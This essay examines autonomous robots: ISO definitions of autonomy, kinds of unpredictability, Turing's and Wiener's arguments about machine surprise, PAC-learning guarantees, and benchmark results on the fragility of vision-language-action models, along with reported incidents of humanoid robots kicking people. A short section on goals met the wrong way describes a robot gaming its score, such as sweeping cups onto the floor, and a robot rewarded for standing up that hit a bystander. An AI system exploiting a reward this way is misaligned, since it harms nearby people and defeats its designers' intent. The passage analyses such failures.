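# Unpredictable and tampered robots: autonomy, malicious alteration and accountability

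## What an autonomous robot is

A robot is a machine that moves itself or other things under the control of a program, which usually responds to measurements from the robot's sensors. Factories have used robot arms for decades to weld and lift. Robots now also clean floors, carry goods through warehouses, assist surgeons and, in humanoid form, perform for crowds in parks and museums. Some repeat a movement that a person specified in advance. Others select their movements as they go, and their makers cannot list in advance everything the robots will do.

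ISO 8373 is the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for robotics. Its current edition (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that motors or other powered parts drive it. A note adds that the robot includes its control system, both hardware and software, so anyone who alters the software has altered the robot. Because the definition also requires autonomy, an arm that a person steers from a distance counts only as a "robotic device", a category that also includes unpowered exoskeletons.

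### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen says to a household robot, "bring me the cup". To respond, the robot has to measure both the room, using cameras and microphones, and its own posture, using encoders in its joints. Software converts the speech to text and estimates from the images where the table, the cup and the people are.

A planner then breaks the request into steps: find the cup, drive to the table, grasp the cup, drive back and hand it over. In many recent robots, the planner is a large language model, often running on a remote server rented from a cloud service. The planner also has to decide what the speaker left unspecified, such as which of two cups to fetch.

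Grasping is harder to plan by rule, because no programmer can list the right finger positions for every cup in every position. Developers therefore often use a learned policy, a mapping from sensor readings to actions that is learned from examples or by trial and error. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Its developers typically start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made while a person guided the robot. This further training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs come close to the recorded movements.

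In use, the model runs in a loop. It outputs a short stretch of movement, takes in new images and outputs the next stretch, so the hand can change course if somebody nudges the cup. The model's parameters as a whole determine what the robot does about handles, and no line in the model reads "if the cup has a handle, take the handle".

The policy's output is still only a target, such as where to move the wrist or how far to close the fingers. A motor controller turns the target into electric current, compares the measured joint angles with the intended ones many times a second, and corrects the difference. This step can fail even when the model's output is sensible. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told a conference in October 2026 that a model's ability to generate sophisticated commands does not guarantee that a robot will execute them exactly. Lebanon24's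 *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026), which relays the remark from the technology site TechNode, also reports that Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost the lower part of its right leg when it landed badly from a sideways jump at the same event.

A robot may also have a safety filter between the policy and the motors. This program changes commands that would break a safety limit, for instance by slowing the arm when a person is within reach. It does not check whether the robot has picked up the right cup.

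Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, divide a robot's operation into five stages: it obtains information, analyses it, generates alternative courses of action, selects one and performs it. When people call a robot autonomous, they mostly mean that it generates and selects the actions itself. A vision-language-action model does not clearly separate those two stages, since it can output a movement without first listing alternatives.

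### Autonomy as a matter of degree

ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". It adds that the degree of autonomy depends on the application, and that one can judge it by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from people. More simply, autonomy is the degree to which a robot selects its own actions from what it senses, without a person choosing each one. This simpler wording has the advantage of also covering actions that nobody wanted, because it leaves out "intended".

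A revision of the standard is under way, and ISO lists the draft as out for enquiry among its members. The draft keeps both definitions. It also sets out four operating modes, which ISO (2025) distinguishes by how, and how far, the operator intervenes:

| Mode | Who or what determines the movement | The cup request in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | An operator, directly | A person steers the arm to the cup |
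| Automatic | A programmed task | The arm repeats a stored reach to a marked spot |
| Semi-autonomous | A program and a person at the same time; either may override the other | A person steers while software prevents collisions |
| Autonomous | The robot, without direct human intervention in its assigned mission | The robot finds and fetches the cup |

These modes are a rough scale of autonomy because they capture a robot's independence from people but not the quality of its decisions, which is the other half of ISO's test. A simple floor cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into a wall and a humanoid that finds one cup among twenty would both be in autonomous mode. So would a service robot standing still and waiting for a command, which is an example from the draft itself. But the modes do show that one machine can switch between them, which the term "autonomous robot" tends to hide. It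 is therefore more useful to ask how autonomous a robot was at a given moment and in a given respect.

The table also separates autonomy from automation. An automatic machine carries out a task that someone has already specified. It may do so for years without human help, but it makes no choices that depend on its surroundings. Alaieri and Vellino argue that a machine that needs no outside input but can only ever make one decision has no meaningful degree of autonomy.

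Remote control differs from autonomy because a person makes the choices while the machine moves, even without a joystick. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated, describes a Unitree humanoid that kicked an engineer while copying human movements in real time. If it copied them faithfully, the robot was reproducing a person's kick, even though it used plenty of AI.

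Autonomy is also different from learning, though people confuse the two. A robot's autonomy depends on how much its rules leave it to decide, whether those rules were programmed or learned. For example, a robot can steer around furniture using only rules that a programmer wrote. A learned policy also need not keep learning after delivery, since developers commonly fix its parameters before then.

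Calling a robot morally autonomous is a much larger claim. Philosophers use "moral autonomy" for the capacity to govern oneself by reasons one accepts as one's own. Alaieri and Vellino treat a robot's autonomy as necessary but not sufficient for ethical agency. On their account, an ethical robot must act as the result of some process that morally obligates it to, rather than merely conform to a norm. The cup robot can fetch the cup, or hurt someone by dropping it, without meeting that condition.

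### A factory arm, a rover and a kick in Urumqi

A robot arm that repeats a fixed path between two conveyor belts senses its own joint angles and works without human intervention, so on a literal reading it meets ISO's definition of autonomy, even though it selects nothing. Alaieri and Vellino discuss a similar case, the collaborative robot Baxter when it only repeats very specific tasks. They say it has some degree of autonomy but can't handle unpredictable situations. That seems right, though for an arm on a truly fixed path the degree is close to zero. If a person steps into the path and the arm has no sensor for people, it will keep moving, as anyone who had read its program could have predicted.

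A rover that avoids rocks by itself is a clearer case of autonomy. Radio signals from Earth take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there around each rock as it comes up. People choose the destination, and the rover is autonomous only in choosing how to get there. It builds a map from its camera images, marks the obstacles and selects a route. Its designers may know every rule in the program and still not know which side of a given rock it will pass, because that depends on ground that no one has seen. A rover can have this kind of autonomy without learning from experience or making moral judgments.

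The third machine is harder to classify. On 1 June 2026 a humanoid robot in a wig was performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in the Xinjiang region of north-west China. It spun, kicked and hit a young boy in the abdomen. His parents went to the police, and he was not seriously hurt, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). The robot was probably a G1, a Unitree humanoid that weighs about 32 kilograms and has joints that deliver more than 100 newton-metres of torque, according to Τα Νέα's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, an entry in a public catalogue of such events, describes the machine as a "likely" G1 and the exact cause of the kick as not established.

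Several reports say that a person was controlling the robot, a claim that appears to come from a single witness. The Hong Kong reporter 林, in *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*, cites the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily and attributes the claim to the boy's parent, who said that the person in charge of the park was operating the robot. The Taiwanese daily 自由時報, in *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), states the claim as fact and credits Chinese media in general. Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* more cautiously notes that accounts of remote control are circulating online without official confirmation.

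The park could have cleared this up but did not. 星岛头条's *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026) reports that the park hung up when Dahe Daily telephoned on 3 June, and that calls to the city's parks and forestry authorities produced no explanation either. The park did publish a video of the robot with a sign around its neck that apologised and blamed its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng.

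The parent may well be right. Remote operation is likely, though nobody has established it. A manager at another amusement park told China Newsweek that people run such robots with a handheld remote controller, which a complete beginner can easily learn to use (中国新闻周刊, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The Urumqi robot also stopped and backed away straight after the kick, which is consistent with an operator having seen what happened, though a programmed pause would look the same on video.

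The robot's kick was autonomous only if software selected it in response to sensor measurements, and none of these accounts contains evidence that it did. If a person pressed a button for the kick, that person chose it, and the software only had to keep the robot upright during the kick. If the robot was playing a stored routine from start to finish, the kick was automated rather than autonomous. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* quotes a commenter who asked who is responsible when a robot harms a human and told readers to assume that nobody was operating the robot, which is a very large assumption in this case.

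Unitree said in September 2026 that its UnifoLM-X2-1.0 model lets humanoids spar on their own, punching, blocking and dodging, according to ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026). The same article notes that the company has not made clear whether the H2-X in its promotional video acted by itself or followed a planned routine. Viewers cannot tell which from the footage.

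### Who counts as a designer

We need to know who a robot's designers are before we can say that it did something they did not foresee. The cup robot might have a body from one manufacturer and a vision-language-action model from a second firm. A third might run the planner on its servers, and a fourth might install the robot, map the kitchen and set the speed limits. All four are designers, because they shape what the robot does before anyone asks it for a cup. Each may know only part of the system. The model's supplier may never have seen this kitchen, and the manufacturer of the arm may not know which model now drives it. If the cloud firm replaces its planner overnight, the robot may act differently in the morning although nobody in the house has touched it.

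Mixed machines of this kind already exist. In the summer of 2026, a video spread online of a Unitree robot apparently running amok and hitting people in China. 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026) identifies the machine as a G1 running a Polish system and reports that an Indonesian marketing team admitted to staging the scene. The Unitree brand was therefore little help in identifying who had shaped the robot's behaviour.

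Designing a robot and operating it overlap. The 2021 vocabulary describes an operator as someone who starts, monitors and stops the robot. The ISO draft adds changing parameters and programs to the operator's tasks, and a person who makes those changes is doing some of the designer's work.

An accident in November 2025 shows why this matters in practice. At the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and "misoperated" the machine. The company that runs the museum's shows said that the robot was a Unitree and, when a reporter asked whether the company had developed it further, replied only that it provides operating services (羊城晚报, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, 2026). In the same article, local officials said that staff were adjusting and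 rehearsing the robot that day, before the show had opened to the public. If adjusting meant changing how the robot moved, those staff were among its designers, whatever the company calls its services, but if they were only running through the moves, they were operators.

Such machines raise two worries. The first is that a robot does something harmful that no designer intended or anticipated, although nobody has tampered with it. A G1 may have done this in February 2026. According to a post by Eren Chen, reproduced in Τα Νέα, training had led the robot to do whatever it took to stand up after a fall, and it kicked a person in the nose while getting up. (In the newspaper's own account, the robot struck him as it fell.) Philosophers who doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for such acts speak of a responsibility gap. The second worry is malicious alteration, in which an outsider,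 an owner or one of the designers deliberately changes the robot's behaviour against the interests of the people it serves or works near.

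## What it means that designers cannot predict a robot

A robot can be statistically predictable, meaning we know how often it will succeed or fail over many runs, or individually predictable, meaning we know what it will do on a particular occasion. If a household robot has fetched a thousand cups and dropped twenty, its owner can expect about two drops in the next hundred fetches, provided the cups and the kitchen stay much the same. The owner may still have no idea whether it will drop the blue cup tomorrow morning. People who call a robot unpredictable often don't say which kind of predictability it lacks.

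### The same average, different mistakes

Systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI successes and failures as a research field of its own, describes six hypothetical self-driving systems whose performance averages 62.5 per cent. One gets worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger with a map can tell fairly well how the trip will go. Another's performance depends on fog, and two more depend on both features in a simple way. The failures of the last two would fit only a complicated function of road and weather, if they have a pattern at all.

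The figures are invented, but the example shows how the two kinds of predictability are connected. A prediction about one trip is usually a statistical prediction about a narrower class of trips, such as those on winding roads in fog. Individual trips therefore become more predictable when someone learns what the failures depend on, even if the robot does not change.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that anticipating each step of a system's behaviour is impractical and often undesirable, and that people should instead predict outcomes such as performance and safety. A passenger, for instance, doesn't need to know every turn of the steering wheel. This approach is reasonable if people predict enough kinds of outcomes. A forecast of successful deliveries would miss a robot hitting somebody with its elbow while delivering a cup.

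Statistical knowledge can also be very limited and still count as knowledge. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises a series of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which found, among other things, that all autonomous systems fail. People can therefore anticipate harm from such a system without knowing when or how it will happen. The summary calls this a "known unknowns" paradox because it makes it hard to decide whether anyone should have foreseen a given accident.

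### Predictable to whom, and in what sense

Much of the careful work on the word "predictable" comes from debates about weapons. *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), which announced a 2020 UNIDIR study of the term, described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Predictability was still among the contested concepts at a UN webinar in May 2026, according to *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026).

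*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) separates predictability from understandability. A predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one does it for reasons that people can follow. As Spazian and colleagues restate the findings, neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. A warehouse robot may surprise a new worker much more often than the engineer who tuned it. If its owner moves it to a crowded hospital, the engineer will also find it harder to predict.

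Spazian and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole machine, including its sensors, motors and control interfaces, and not only at its AI. The parts can interact in hidden ways, as can several robots working together, and these interactions may create unintended feedback loops. Each of a robot's designers may therefore be able to predict their own part but not the whole robot.

The same summary describes autonomous weapons as "inherently unpredictable". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that predictability varies with the observer and the setting, unless "inherently" means something weaker than it seems to.

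A robot is unpredictable in principle if nobody could work out its next action even with complete knowledge of its program, internal state and surroundings, and unlimited time to calculate. It is unpredictable in practice if people merely lack some of that knowledge or time. On the usual reading of quantum physics, a robot that based its decisions on radioactive decay would be unpredictable in principle, but hardly any robots work this way. Even the "random" numbers in ordinary software mostly come from a fixed formula, so anyone with the formula and its starting value could reproduce them.

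Practical unpredictability is far more common. The Mars rover's route is unpredictable only in this sense. If a robot uses a learned policy whose parameters no longer change, engineers can often reproduce much the same command after an accident by feeding the recorded camera images into a copy. They could not do this before the accident because they did not have the images. A bystander is equally unprepared for either kind of unpredictability, but the distinction matters to designers because they can reduce the practical kind by testing more, simulating faster or restricting where the robot goes.

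### Random, unreliable and opaque machines

A robot can act randomly at each step and still produce a predictable result. If a floor cleaner turns through a random angle whenever it bumps into something, its makers can predict fairly accurately how much of a room it will cover in an hour, even though nobody can predict which way it will turn at the next chair leg.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Turing (1950) recommended a random element for machines that learn. He gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that picks numbers at random may try them in any order, but it can only finish at 81, because no other number in that range qualifies.

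A program can also be unpredictable without using randomness. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. He gave no proof, but his claim is plausible, and modern encryption relies on programs with much the same property. Someone who watches a robot without access to its software faces the same problem as someone trying to predict Turing's program from its replies.

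A robot's body can have a similar effect. Suppose someone shoves two humanoids that run identical, deterministic software. If both are close to tipping over, a tiny difference in the force or in the angle of a foot can leave one standing and the other on the floor. The designers cannot measure the shove precisely enough, or early enough, to predict the result.

An unreliable robot can still be predictable. If a robot with a worn gripper drops every wet glass, its owner can expect the failure and give it dry mugs instead. Another robot might drop one glass in two hundred, with no pattern that anyone can find, which makes it more reliable than the first but harder to plan around. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* holds that people should prefer the more predictable system, all else being equal. But all else is often not equal, and a robot that is certain to fail is of little use even though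 its failure is predictable.

A machine is opaque when people cannot follow how it arrives at its actions, but it can still be predictable. Suppose a factory arm uses a learned policy to sort two kinds of bracket, always in the same closed cell under the same lamps. Its engineers may be unable to say what any of the policy's parameters contribute, yet still correctly predict, shift after shift, which tray each bracket will land in. The Mars rover, by contrast, is unpredictable even though its designers can follow how it arrives at its actions.

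People can predict something without understanding what goes on inside it, as they routinely do with dogs and horses. Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of its inner workings but may still, to some extent, predict what it does. Article 36, an organisation that works on the control of weapons, ties prediction more closely to understanding. It argued in a podcast that users need a sufficient understanding of a system "because without that we will lose predictability", which is too strong if taken strictly.

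Still, Article 36 has a point, because a prediction based only on a track record holds only while conditions resemble those of the past, and nobody can tell from the record which conditions matter. The engineers who cannot explain their bracket-sorting arm may not discover that it depended on the lighting until somebody replaces a lamp, whereas someone who understood the policy might have warned them beforehand.

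However, explaining a robot's failure afterwards is no substitute for predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. This seems right for the person waiting for the parcel, but an engineer trying to prevent the next failure can often use a good explanation of this one to predict it.

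### Lovelace, Turing and Wiener on surprise

There is an old argument that designers cannot really be in this position, because a machine does only what they programmed it to do. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A machine does only what its program makes it do.
2. The programmer knows the program.
3. Whoever knows a program knows what it will do.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot surprise its programmer.

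The classic source is a remark in *Notes by the Translator*, which the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843 with her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine. The engine was a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

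Lovelace's remark is about originality, and she did not conclude from it that a machine can never "take us by surprise", a claim Turing discussed as a variant of her objection. In the fuller passage that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, she went on to predict that the engine would influence science itself, because putting formulae into a form it could work through would show many subjects in "new lights". So she expected mathematicians to learn something in the process.

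Turing replied that machines surprised him very often. He admitted that this was largely his own fault, because he calculated too little or too hastily before deciding what to expect. Although a more careful programmer would have fewer surprises, Turing used the admission to attack the premise that whoever knows a program knows what it will do. He thought people accept this premise because they mistakenly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A chess player, for example, can know the rules perfectly without knowing who will win.

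Turing expected critics to answer that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when a person or a book is the cause. The dispute hardly matters for robots, because a designer whose robot unexpectedly drives into a glass door has failed to predict it, whoever deserves credit for the surprise.

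Later in the article, Turing also challenged the premise that the programmer knows the program. Someone using a machine for ordinary computation aims to have a clear picture of its state at every moment, but a learning machine changes some of its rules with experience, and its teacher may not know what they have become. The rules that govern how it learns can stay fixed. Turing compared these fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it. A designer may therefore know the learning procedure completely but know very little about the resulting policy.

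In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He especially disputed the inference that people can therefore step in whenever they like. He granted that, in principle, people may sooner or later understand any machine they make, but argued that they may do so too late to prevent harm. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

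Wiener thus challenges an unstated assumption of the four-line argument, that the programmer's knowledge arrives in time to be useful. His point applies even to a perfectly careful programmer. If a robot acts in a tenth of a second but working out what it will do takes an hour, the programmer gets the right answer about an hour after the robot has acted.

His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. The programmer supplied a list of factors, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and the program chose the move with the highest weighted score. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Because the weights came from the games and not from the programmer, the example again undermines the premise that the programmer knows the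 program.

Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This goes further than the example supports. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves, but he could surely still switch the machine off, and he could predict with growing confidence that he would lose. Wiener also reported that the program was predictably clumsy in the endgame, because it used the same strategy even when few pieces were left. So the programmer could predict a fair amount about the games statistically, even though he couldn't predict individual moves.

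The remaining premise is that a machine does only what its program makes it do. Neither author really disputes this for software, though Turing restricted it by distinguishing "errors of conclusion", which a faultless machine can make, from "errors of functioning", which come from mechanical or electrical faults. Only an abstract machine is free of errors of functioning. A robot's joints wear out and its batteries run down, so the premise is not strictly true of robots. Even where the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because a robot can do exactly what its program makes it do and still surprise everyone who wrote the program.

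### What learning theory promises

Designers who cannot deduce what a learned policy will do may still be able to guarantee how often it will be wrong. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) observe that a learning robot's user manual would ideally guarantee how the robot will behave under normal conditions. They examine whether the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning could support such a guarantee. This theory studies which rules a computer can, with high probability, learn from examples with only a small error and a reasonable amount of computation.

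A simple case shows how such a guarantee works. A robot has to learn whether to grasp an object, and it chooses from a finite number of rules, written |H|. Its training examples are correctly labeled situations, drawn independently and at random from those it will meet. At least one rule is always right. The robot picks any rule that fits all the examples.

The danger is that a bad rule fits the examples by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of situations. Such a rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). If we want this probability to be no greater than some small number δ, we can solve for m:

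m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, the learner has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ covers the risk of an unlucky training set, and the ε covers mistakes in later use.

Suppose twenty yes-or-no settings define a rule, so |H| is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Let the tolerated error rate be 1 per cent (ε = 0.01) and the tolerated risk of bad luck be one in a thousand (δ = 0.001). Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 6.91. Dividing their sum, 20.77, by 0.01 gives just over 2,077, so 2,078 examples are enough.

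About two thousand examples are enough to choose among a million rules, and no one has to understand the rule that is chosen. Doubling the number of rules requires only about 70 more examples, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, |H|. Halving the error rate, however, doubles the number of examples needed.

A modern robot's model might have a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Such a model can take 2^(16 billion) different forms, for which the same formula gives about 1.1 trillion examples. That many examples are enough but may not be necessary. A large model may do well with far fewer, though this formula would not guarantee it.

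Designers can avoid the problem by testing the finished policy on fresh situations. They are then checking one rule instead of choosing among many, so |H| is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With the same ε and δ, the formula requires 691 trials without a failure, however large or opaque the policy is. If the true error rate were above 1 per cent, the probability of such a run would be below one in a thousand. However, showing in the same way that a robot fails less than once in a million trials would take about 6.9 million flawless ones.

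### What the guarantee leaves out

Even with this guarantee, designers do not know which objects the robot will get wrong. If it handles 500 objects a day with an error rate of 1 per cent, it makes five mistakes a day on average. Those mistakes may also be concentrated in one kind of situation. If a child's hand is next to the cup in 1 per cent of situations, a rule that fails in all of those and nowhere else still satisfies the bound.

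PAC learning also counts all errors equally, so a missed cup and a crushed finger are each one mistake. Marino and Tamburrini note that it offers no assurance that the rare departures from the intended behaviour "will not be particularly disastrous". Designers can partly fix this by counting only dangerous errors and requiring a far smaller ε for them, but someone must then list those errors beforehand, which is difficult for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

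The most serious omission is changed conditions. The calculation assumes that training examples and later situations come from the same fixed distribution. If a robot is trained in tidy kitchens and sold to a family with three dogs, the formula can't be used to predict whether it will do well or badly there, and collecting another ten thousand examples from tidy kitchens would not help.

Marino and Tamburrini list further assumptions that designers may be unable to check. One is that the available rules include a close approximation of the right one, which is hard to verify when nobody can write the right one down, as with recognising a tiger in a picture. Another is that every training example is correctly labelled. They also cite a 1988 result by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant that some logically simple classes of rules are not PAC-learnable. One such class includes the rule "grasp it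 if it is dry and light, or if it is metal and empty". On a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find a rule of this form that fits the data, so the obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of examples.

In practice, designers mostly rely on test sets, which are examples kept out of training. If the robot does about as well on these as on its training examples, they take this as evidence that it will do well elsewhere. Marino and Tamburrini warn that the policy may have overfitted, meaning that it matches the training examples better than it matches the task. They cite an experiment with decision trees, a simple kind of learned rule, in which overfitting to noisy data reduced accuracy by 10 to 25 per cent on most problems. When engineers adjust a robot after every disappointing test and repeat the same test, they gradually fit the robot to the test set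 as well.

Test results therefore support a prediction only if the examples are representative of the situations the robot will meet. According to Marino and Tamburrini, justifying that assumption looks as difficult as justifying inductive reasoning in general, which philosophers call the problem of induction. This is perhaps a little too pessimistic, because people make well-founded predictions without having solved that problem, and a designer can compare the homes in the test with the customers' homes. But that comparison requires evidence about homes, and laboratory trials cannot supply it, however many the robot completes without error.

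## How autonomy produces unforeseen behaviour

A robot that passes every laboratory trial can still do something in a customer's kitchen that no designer anticipated, even if nobody has tampered with it. Some causes depend on learning and others on the robot's surroundings, so it is unclear how much autonomy is to blame.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Suppose developers make a hundred recordings of a person guiding a robot arm to put a can of soup in a basket, and the can always starts just left of the basket. They want the arm to learn "pick up the soup", but "reach to the left of the basket and close the fingers" fits the recordings equally well. Training only brings the model's outputs closer to the recorded movements, so it doesn't favour the first rule over the second. The developers may not find out which rule the arm has learned until someone puts the can somewhere else.

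Something like this happens in real models. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined ten vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. When they gave one model, OpenVLA-OFT, a blank instruction, its success at picking up objects hardly changed, except on the longest tasks, where it fell considerably. They then changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup.

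OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded in 97.1 per cent of ordinary tests, so a designer could reasonably have expected it to fetch the sauce on request. Those tests did not reveal the problem because, in the object-picking tasks, the model could apparently identify the right object from the images alone. Rewording the instructions would not have revealed it either. Across the ten models, rewording lowered success rates by about 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop among the seven kinds of change that Fei and colleagues tried. Someone might have mistaken that relatively small drop for a sign that the models understood language well.

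Fei and colleagues conclude that the models memorise where objects are rather than learning what they are. They report that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models, while moving the target object significantly lowered success. Their conclusion is plausible, but a model might also recognise the moved object and still fail because its training included no similar reach.

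### A goal met in the wrong way

When a robot learns by trial and error, its designers write a rule for scoring its behaviour instead of collecting examples. The score stands in for what they want, and the robot may find a way to raise it that they would have ruled out if they had thought of it. If a kitchen robot earns a point for every second that the table is free of dirty cups, it can earn the maximum score by sweeping the cups onto the floor.

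A Unitree G1 reportedly kicked a person in the nose while getting up. This may have happened because its training rewarded standing up and did not sufficiently penalise hitting a bystander.

A robot can behave in unforeseen ways even if it doesn't learn. A hand-written route planner that minimises travel time may send a delivery robot between a parent and a toddler because its designers didn't account for toddlers. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine in time should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Designers can add a penalty for each bad solution they think of, but the robot may still choose one they haven't foreseen.

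### Conditions unlike those of training

Moving a robot's camera even slightly can cause large errors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, point out that most vision-language-action models take in images from the camera's point of view but output movements measured from the robot's base. To convert one into the other, a model has to account for the camera's position, which is not among its inputs. If the camera never moves during training, the model can memorise a single conversion. If someone then swung the camera 15 degrees around the base, a model that applied the old conversion exactly would miss an object 60 centimetres from the base by about 16 centimetres.

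*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of many such changes on seven publicly available models. Each model first attempted 40 LIBERO tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, five times each without disturbance. It then attempted each task five times under each of 22 disturbances at each of three strengths. This made 200 undisturbed and 13,200 disturbed runs per model, or 93,800 runs in total.

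Ten of the disturbances affected the camera images, for instance by blurring them or covering part of the view. Four affected the instruction, three the robot's measurements of its posture, and three the commands sent to the motors. The last two changed the scene by adding objects or altering their weight and friction. Only one disturbance was active at a time, and the models' parameters stayed fixed.

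| Model | Success undisturbed (%) | Success disturbed (%) | Weakest area, with share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | Camera images, 58% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | Posture measurements, 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | Instruction, 59% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | Posture measurements, 56% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | Posture measurements, 42% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | Posture measurements, 45% |
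| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | Camera images, 39% |

Under disturbance, every model's success rate fell by at least a third, and the undisturbed results did not reliably predict the size of the drop. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded 95 per cent of the time when undisturbed, but their success rates differed by almost eight percentage points under disturbance.

These averages may overstate how fragile the models are. At the mildest strength, π0.5 succeeded in 60.5 to 76 per cent of runs under each of the 22 disturbances, far below its normal 97 per cent. Even image compression that a person would hardly notice lowered its success by more than 22 points. π0.5 also did better with five extra objects on the table (93 per cent) than with one (75.5 per cent), a difference too large to be chance with 200 runs each. This pattern suggests that something other than the disturbances lowered success in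 the disturbed runs by about twenty points. Chen and colleagues discuss small reversals of this kind but not the general drop. If the averages do overstate fragility, large differences between disturbances would still remain.

### Why the spread matters more than the average

The models differed widely in how well they coped with some disturbances. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2 per cent of its normal success and TBD-VLA kept 69 per cent. When the instruction contained irrelevant clauses, the share ranged from 0.4 to 72 per cent across models. But covering part of the camera's view hurt every model badly, leaving them with between 23 and 44 per cent.

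A designer choosing between π0.5 and TBD-VLA by their average performance under disturbance would pick π0.5, which is about three points better. That would be the wrong choice for a robot that works from a shaking camera, because under the strongest motion blur π0.5 succeeded in only 1 run out of 200, while TBD-VLA succeeded in 129. π0.5 does suit a robot with unreliable joint sensors, since it succeeded in 141 runs out of 200 when the posture measurements were missing altogether, while TBD-VLA succeeded in 1.

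The average also depends on the mix of disturbances. Chen and colleagues gave all 22 equal weight, so disturbances to the camera image count five times as much in total as disturbances to the scene. They acknowledge that a robot that often suffers communication delays may need a different profile from one that works in bad light, and no customer's home will have exactly the mix they used. The separate results can be used to predict behaviour in narrower classes of situation and help designers choose improvements, such as a camera with a faster shutter.

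The strength of a disturbance matters too. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 per cent of its normal success under mild blur, 28.6 per cent under medium blur and 2.2 per cent under strong blur, so testing would give some warning. But adding a single irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced it to 1 success in 200 runs. This is surprising because, in the tests by Fei and colleagues, the model often succeeded without any instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest examining the formatting of instructions, among other things, so the fault may be fairly trivial. It could still surprise an owner who says "bring me the cup, the kettle has just boiled".

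### A second benchmark, and changes in combination

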